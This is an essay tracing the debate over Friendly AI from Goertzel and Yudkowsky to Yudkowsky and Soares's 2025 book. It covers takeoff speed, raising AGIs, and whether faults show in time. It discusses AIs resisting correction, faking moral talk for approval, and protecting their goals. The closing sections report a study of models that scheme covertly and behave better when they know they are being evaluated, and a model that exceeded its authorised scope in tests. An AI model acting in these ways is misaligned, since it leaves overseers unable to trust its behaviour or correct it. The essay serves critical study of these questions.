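Piaget thought that children revise their way of thinking when experience no longer fits it. Kohlberg believed that moral reasoning improves when people have to see a dispute from someone else's position and encounter arguments slightly better than their own. Human teachers could try to give an AGI both kinds of experience. Goertzel already thought of Novamente as progressing through stages much like Piaget's.

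Virtual worlds were a convenient place to do it. According to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile written around 2008, Novamente was concentrating on intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds. A simulated body lets a young AGI handle objects and deal with other characters without the accurate sight and hearing that Goertzel was putting off in 2002. If it took another character's toy, for example, its teachers could replay the scene with the roles reversed. They could also undo the damage from a mistake, which makes early lessons safe, but they would learn little about how the AGI would behave where harm is permanent.

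It is hard to say what would move an AGI from one moral stage to the next. Yudkowsky's selfish AI cooperates because cooperation is rewarded, which fits Kohlberg's first level exactly. Children usually leave this level, but they have brains that respond to other people's distress and approval. An AGI without such responses might use its improving intelligence to judge more accurately when cooperation would benefit it. It could also learn to talk like someone at the highest level if its teachers rewarded such talk. Kohlberg's method is particularly vulnerable to this because he classified people by the reasons they gave for their answers to moral dilemmas.

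Gilligan's sequence is more helpful because it concerns whom a person cares about. But it describes people who can already form attachments, and an AGI's builders would have to create that ability. Teachers can use a theory of stages to decide what to look for and which lessons to try next, but it doesn't give the student a motive to care about the lessons.

Nobody had an AGI in 2008 that could go through these stages, so the theory remained a proposal for how to raise one. Novamente could use its game characters to test learning methods on simple tasks, but not to test whether a system with mature ethics would keep those ethics after redesigning itself.

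### The critic who directed research

By then Goertzel was also the Institute's director of research. According to the Alignment Forum's page on him, he held the title in 2008, when the Institute and Novamente were funding OpenCog, an open-source AI framework he had originated, and he disagreed with the Institute's arguments about the need for Friendly AI. According to *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, he was responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division.

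Goertzel apparently drew no salary from the Institute, although his title suggests regular employment. One insider later listed his appointment and OpenCog among the steps the Institute had taken to become more credible. Some potential supporters had wanted the Institute to write code, and others had complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials. The insider thought neither step had changed much.

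The arrangement is therefore poor evidence that the Institute had adopted Goertzel's view, though it is in tension with the first-try requirement. Supporting OpenCog made sense if the Institute thought the project was still far from human level, or hoped to influence it before it reached that level. In either case, some building could go on before the theory was complete, which is close to what Goertzel had asked for in 2003.

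### A rise that takes two years

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might transform the world. That December Yudkowsky listed his positions, deliberately without justifying them. He still expected self-improvement to produce a rapid rise in ability, which he now called a "FOOM", but added that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

He measured time in computing steps. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps one after another in a week, 10^17 in two years and nearly 10^19 in a century, so a week and a century differ by only about four factors of ten. If the rise could take anywhere from 10^10 to 10^25 steps, with each factor of ten equally likely, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of taking between a week and a century. However, a young AI may have to wait for new chips, experiments or human teachers, and these delays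 would make a rise on a human timescale more likely than a count of steps suggests.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had defined a soft takeoff as one that lasts months or years, so a two-year rise is soft by his own definition. He now claimed that the core of his argument did not need a hard takeoff. This challenged Goertzel's 2003 suggestion that much of what the Institute said applied mainly to a hard takeoff.

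Whether Yudkowsky was right depends on how much of the two years builders could use. If an AI's ability doubles 24 times during the rise, and its faults become visible two doublings before it can resist correction, the builders have 14 hours to act in a one-week rise, two months in a two-year rise, and 20 months in a 20-year rise. Two months may be enough to repair a fault that somebody has noticed, but even 20 months will not help if nobody notices it. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that testing is not enough to guarantee that an AI has acquired the intended values.

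So his claim holds against builders who rely on watching behaviour. It is less convincing against those who use the time to examine the AI's internals or develop new tests, as Goertzel proposed in 2004, because they might find some faults that behaviour does not reveal. But two years is very little time for that work, and even less for Goertzel's plan to educate the public before anyone decides to go ahead.

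Hanson objected that if people could see the AI after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The reply was that the rise would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Other commenters on the post argued about whether an unhappy insider would go public, and one pointed out that Google and hedge funds manage to protect their source code. Secrecy might stop outsiders from interfering, but the builders could still see their own AI. Secrecy would also keep out the independent reviewers most likely to notice what the builders had missed.

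The builders relied even more on the time before the rise begins. Yudkowsky thought strong self-improvement would probably start well before an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory. In a later essay quoted in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Goertzel explained that he thought a hard takeoff very unlikely before an AGI reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and that he expected a somewhat gradual path to that point. If he was right, builders could spend years with a system intelligent enough to discuss its values but not yet able to escape correction.

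A commenter on Yudkowsky's list gave a reason to expect such a period. A program that learns to optimise loops in code can improve all its own software and then stop improving, because it has learned only one kind of improvement. The commenter expected machines to take over more of their own design gradually, with people involved for a long time. Another commenter answered that a program able to discover that improvement would need general learning ability, and that each discovery could speed up the next. The second commenter conceded that later improvements might be harder to find and less useful, and that the process could take days or years.

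## How the same dispute was argued after 2008

By October 2010 Goertzel had given up his title of director of research at the Institute, though he was still an adviser. He said he had never directed anything there except OpenCog. That month he wrote his most direct attack on the requirement that Friendly AI be right the first time. An earlier blog post about his current project had drawn many comments saying that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and one reader had compared it to committing the Holocaust.

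In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. Yudkowsky's 2001 rule could be defended as engineering caution, since it is sensible to prepare for unlikely events. But the Scary Idea is a forecast, so its supporters had to show that the disaster was likely.

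### The argument Goertzel reconstructed

Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself. The argument has four premises in the full essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished.

| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans. | This was reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced. Great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
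| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them. | He doubted it. Human values have changed over time, already take many forms, and seemed to him fairly robust. |
| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans have little hope of stopping it. | It was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever human. |
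| Unless the AGI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect humans' right to exist. | He had no strong sense of the odds. He expected experiments on early AGIs to show what they depended on. |

He agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. His answer about fragile values is the weakest of the four. Human values have survived much change, but always in people, whose brains are much alike. A Roman and a modern Londoner disagree about slavery, yet both get hungry and love their children. We can't infer from their disagreement how far an AGI's values could depart from ours before it stopped protecting us.

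Goertzel named Robin Hanson among the well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. Hanson's response, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, only partly supported Goertzel. Hanson doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team could restrain such a machine with a provably friendly design. But he expected competition to produce future creatures whose values and behaviour we would dislike, and in that sense he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He was fairly content for our descendants' values to differ from ours, and thought a world government to prevent this would be a worse risk.

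The risk could be large even if the Scary Idea is wrong. If, to use invented figures, a hard takeoff had a 50% chance of happening and would then end badly half the time, the chance of disaster would be 25%. That is not "highly likely", but few people would accept it on behalf of everyone alive. Goertzel weighed the risk against the harm of delay. Advanced AGI might save people who were dying, and he doubted that unaided humans could manage the other dangerous technologies they were developing. He gave no figures for either side, so he was judging which danger felt more real to him. He said he worried much more about nasty people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

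As in 2006, he doubted that anyone could guarantee an AGI's safety, and added that physicists might later revise the laws a safety proof relied on. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its goals as it modified itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

His alternative was to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", much like the AI Big Brother of 2004. The plan still depended on the faults that would matter later showing up in early AGIs, so it was still vulnerable to silent failure.

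### Nobody proposes to build a random mind

Goertzel took up the argument again in early 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they discussed a class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon, one of Muehlhauser's co-authors, had defended the Scary Idea. By Goertzel's account, she argued that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unFriendly. He told her this was irrelevant, because he wanted to give an AGI a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. He said she then fell back on the argument that it was better to be safe than sorry.

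Goertzel was right that what is true of random minds need not be true of minds people build. People routinely write sentences, even though a random string of letters is almost never one. But they can do this because they can read and correct what they have written, and Goertzel had not shown that an AGI's teachers could read its values.

Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser promised to write up whatever he still believed after formalising the arguments. He also said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. His statement came nearly eleven years after *Creating Friendly AI* and supports Goertzel's 2003 complaint that he could not get even a rough probability from Yudkowsky's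 writings.

A commenter on the dialogue thought that the argument was simple:

1. A hard takeoff will quickly make an AI overwhelmingly powerful.
2. During the takeoff the AI will come to understand its own design and fix its goals permanently, even if they could change before.
3. Unless those goals include everything that matters to humans, the AI will use its power with horrible results.
4. An AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself.

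Goertzel's reply about random minds does not answer this version of the argument. He could have replied that a well-raised AGI would have good values by the time its goals became fixed. But he would then have accepted that the values must be right before a deadline, and would have disagreed only about how exact they had to be and whether teachers could instill them in time. The demand that the goals include *everything* that matters is a stronger form of the premise that values are fragile.

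### Goals too stupid for a superintelligence

Goertzel also argued that a real superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a stupid goal. His example was an AI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it would keep the goal, because changing it would leave the universe with fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel suspected that such an AI could not exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected a real mind to depend partly on unconscious processes that interact with the world. He thought these processes might lead it away from stupid goals.

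In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replied that what was possible in principle hardly mattered. He proposed an "interdependency thesis", under which an AI's level of intelligence in practice strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He doubted, for instance, that a superintelligence would devote itself to calculating the digits of pi. A reader answered that people already devote their lives to pi and have built custom supercomputers to calculate it. A commenter on Hanson's post had similarly argued that a pocket calculator keeps its goal separate from its problem-solving machinery, so the machinery could in principle improve without limit while the goal stayed the same.

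These examples are good evidence about what is possible, but Goertzel's thesis was about what is likely, and he admitted he had no rigorous argument for it. Even if the thesis is true, it offers people little protection, because an AI could turn the Earth into a vast laboratory without having a stupid goal. If contact with the universe can move an AI away from bad goals, it might also move the AI away from the good ones its teachers gave it, as Goertzel had feared in 2002.

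Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about subgoals. Bostrom had argued that some subgoals, such as preserving one's final goals, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel thought this followed only if something like natural selection had shaped the agents. Muehlhauser replied that the ability to plan was enough, and that a superhuman AGI would look for ways around any hard-wired rule that blocked its goal. Muehlhauser had the better argument, because a route planner can add a fuel stop to a long journey without having been selected to seek fuel. Goertzel fairly pointed out that "a wide range" of goals is not nearly all of them, so careful engineers might build an exception, though they would need to know how.

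The same disagreement affected the Nanny, which Goertzel thought could be well above human level without needing to modify itself radically. Muehlhauser expected advanced AIs to try to improve themselves to achieve their goals. If he was right, the builders of a Nanny would also have to make its goals last as it modified itself.

Goertzel ended by observing that both sides' intuitions went further than their arguments. The Institute's members felt that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, but could argue only that it plausibly might. He felt that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could argue only that this was plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping somebody else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. Most societies do treat research this way, but it is a poor rule for this case, because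 if the Institute's weaker claim was true, the project put people at risk who had no say in it.

### Wang on educating an AGI

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, disagreed with the Institute more fundamentally. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) described one proposed solution, which is to give an AI human goals before it improves itself beyond human control. This requires programmers to get the goals right the first time. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang argued that no programmer could meet that requirement.

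He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt without enough knowledge or resources. An AGI of this kind derives new goals from old ones using its beliefs, which come from experience and may be false. The new goals need not follow logically from the old ones and can come to outweigh them. For example, a household robot that must keep the house tidy might learn that visitors make a mess and form the goal of keeping them out. If the family later decides it prefers company to tidiness, the robot may still turn people away. Two AGIs with the same design could therefore acquire very different goals from different experiences.

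Wang concluded that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He compared AGI designers to parents, who cannot arrange to have only babies who will never become criminals. He expected people to learn how to educate AGIs by interacting with baby AGIs, and thought no one could make an AGI safe before anyone knew how to build one. He did not promise that education would be enough, since even a well-meaning system can do harm through ignorance.

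Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's subgoals would change with experience, but expected it to protect its final goals. He also said that most open problems in AI safety, such as working out what humans want, could be studied without a working AGI. When Wang said that only more research on all related topics could bring greater safety, Muehlhauser asked whether this also applied to research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence to ask other AI researchers to slow down.

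The central disagreement was whether an AGI would have final goals that it protects. If Wang was right that it would not, the AI would lack the main reason Yudkowsky gave for resisting correction, which would help its teachers. But good values would be no more permanent than bad ones, so education could never stop, and Wang conceded that nobody can fully control a system's experience. If Muehlhauser was right, education would work only until the final goals became fixed. Teachers would have limited time on Wang's view too, because they would eventually lose control of the AI's experience.

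Readers of the dialogue argued about the comparison with children. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, and that an AGI would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that restrain most humans. This reader thought Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, but no reason to keep funding AGI. Another replied that children usually grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan. In a further comment, a reader asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The comparison is weak on this point because human upbringing has only ever had to produce adults whom other adults can restrain.

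### A curriculum for OpenCog

Goertzel was meanwhile working out the details of such an education. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) looked for ways to make friendliness more likely, without trying to guarantee it. They linked several kinds of memory to kinds of moral learning. An AGI could judge a new situation by remembering similar ones, learn good habits through imitation and reward, sense other people's feelings by mirroring them, and reason from explicit principles. They thought a mature mind would balance all of these.

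Teachers would therefore tell stories, demonstrate and point things out as well as explain. They would teach an AGI to share before discussing justice in the abstract. Human players would teach OpenCog characters in a game world, where the AGI could also watch how its teachers treated others. Teachers would explain why they rewarded or reproached the AGI, and it could ask about any inconsistency between their words and actions.

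This is better than the pleasure control of 2002, because reasons and varied examples make it easier to distinguish someone's happiness from a smile. But Goertzel and Pitt proposed to start OpenCog with goals biased toward winning the teacher's approval, and an AGI with that bias can use everything it learns about ethics to win more approval.

They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be slow and to involve people and other AGIs, because they thought an AGI would be less likely to go wrong if it worked with others. The AGI would therefore need a strong built-in motivation to consult others about changes to itself. Builders would have to get that motivation right before self-improvement began, so even this plan for gradual teaching has a small part that must be right the first time.

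Goertzel and Pitt's last proposal was to develop AGI sooner. They argued that the same AGI design would take longer to develop with the computers and software of 2012 than with those of 2022, giving ethical theory more time to keep up. Yudkowsky had similarly warned in 2001 that better hardware would make a takeoff faster. He concluded that safety work should start early, while Goertzel and Pitt concluded that building AGI should start early too. But an early start may not keep the pace slow. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting practical results to attract more resources to AGI, and although they hoped that work on ethics would also benefit, they had no way to ensure that it kept up.

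### Karnofsky on untested theory

Holden Karnofsky, who was not trying to build AGI, was co-executive director of GiveWell, which had been asked to evaluate the Institute as a charity. In May 2012 he argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute's own approach was dangerous (Karnofsky, 2012).

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces Karnofsky's description of a best case, in which the Institute has built a superintelligence and has a formal argument that its goals are Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched it on. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this would be the world's largest bet on a complex theory, with no experiment to test it first. He admitted that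 he had no tight argument for the figure.

Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai that cryptographers, despite decades of practice, still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to define security badly. He added that an AI with sound goals might still have a faulty model of the world, and that the fault could stay hidden until the AI had substantially changed its surroundings. A mistaken proof could leave researchers as falsely confident as the programmer in Yudkowsky's story of the selfish AI.

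One reply on the page was that Friendliness is hard, but that not trying is worse because it would almost certainly produce an unFriendly AI. On this view, the objection depended on Karnofsky's next one, that people could build a safer AI that works as a tool, much as a map program suggests a route without driving the car. Muehlhauser defended that reading, and Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* dealt only with tools. Muehlhauser had also read a draft of the critique, and commented that its complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing.

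The reply is sound as a comparison between careful and careless builders, but it does not explain why even a careful team should switch on a machine it cannot test. Karnofsky's objection does not help Goertzel either, because experiments on a weak AGI would not test the superintelligence.

### The single chance, restated in 2025

Yudkowsky eventually concluded that nobody should switch on an AGI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the renamed Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the periods before and after an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Builders can test and correct AIs only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to that of a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair after launch.

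This version depends less on the speed of takeoff than the 2001 argument did, because an AI that improves slowly also reaches a point where people can no longer correct it. Yudkowsky once hoped that a careful team would design a Friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Companies now train their AIs instead of designing them piece by piece, and he and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to give such a system the right goals. They now want governments to halt the work everywhere.

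The book's argument directly challenges Goertzel's programme of studying early AGIs, since everything he learned would come from before the dividing line. But engineers do send probes to other planets successfully, because they can learn a good deal about conditions in space from conditions on the ground. Evidence can at least begin to show how much researchers can learn about a more powerful AI from a controllable one.

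### Whether faults show in time

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But during training the models also became more aware that they were being evaluated, and they behaved better when they were aware of it. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Their result supports Yudkowsky's worry that a system can pass its tests for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

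A case from September 2026 supports the builders. According to a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public that October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The fault appeared while the company could still act on it, as Goertzel and Hibbard had expected faults to do. But finding this fault does not show how many others remain undetected.

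Neither case involves a system beyond human correction. OpenAI could retrain o3, and it could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public.
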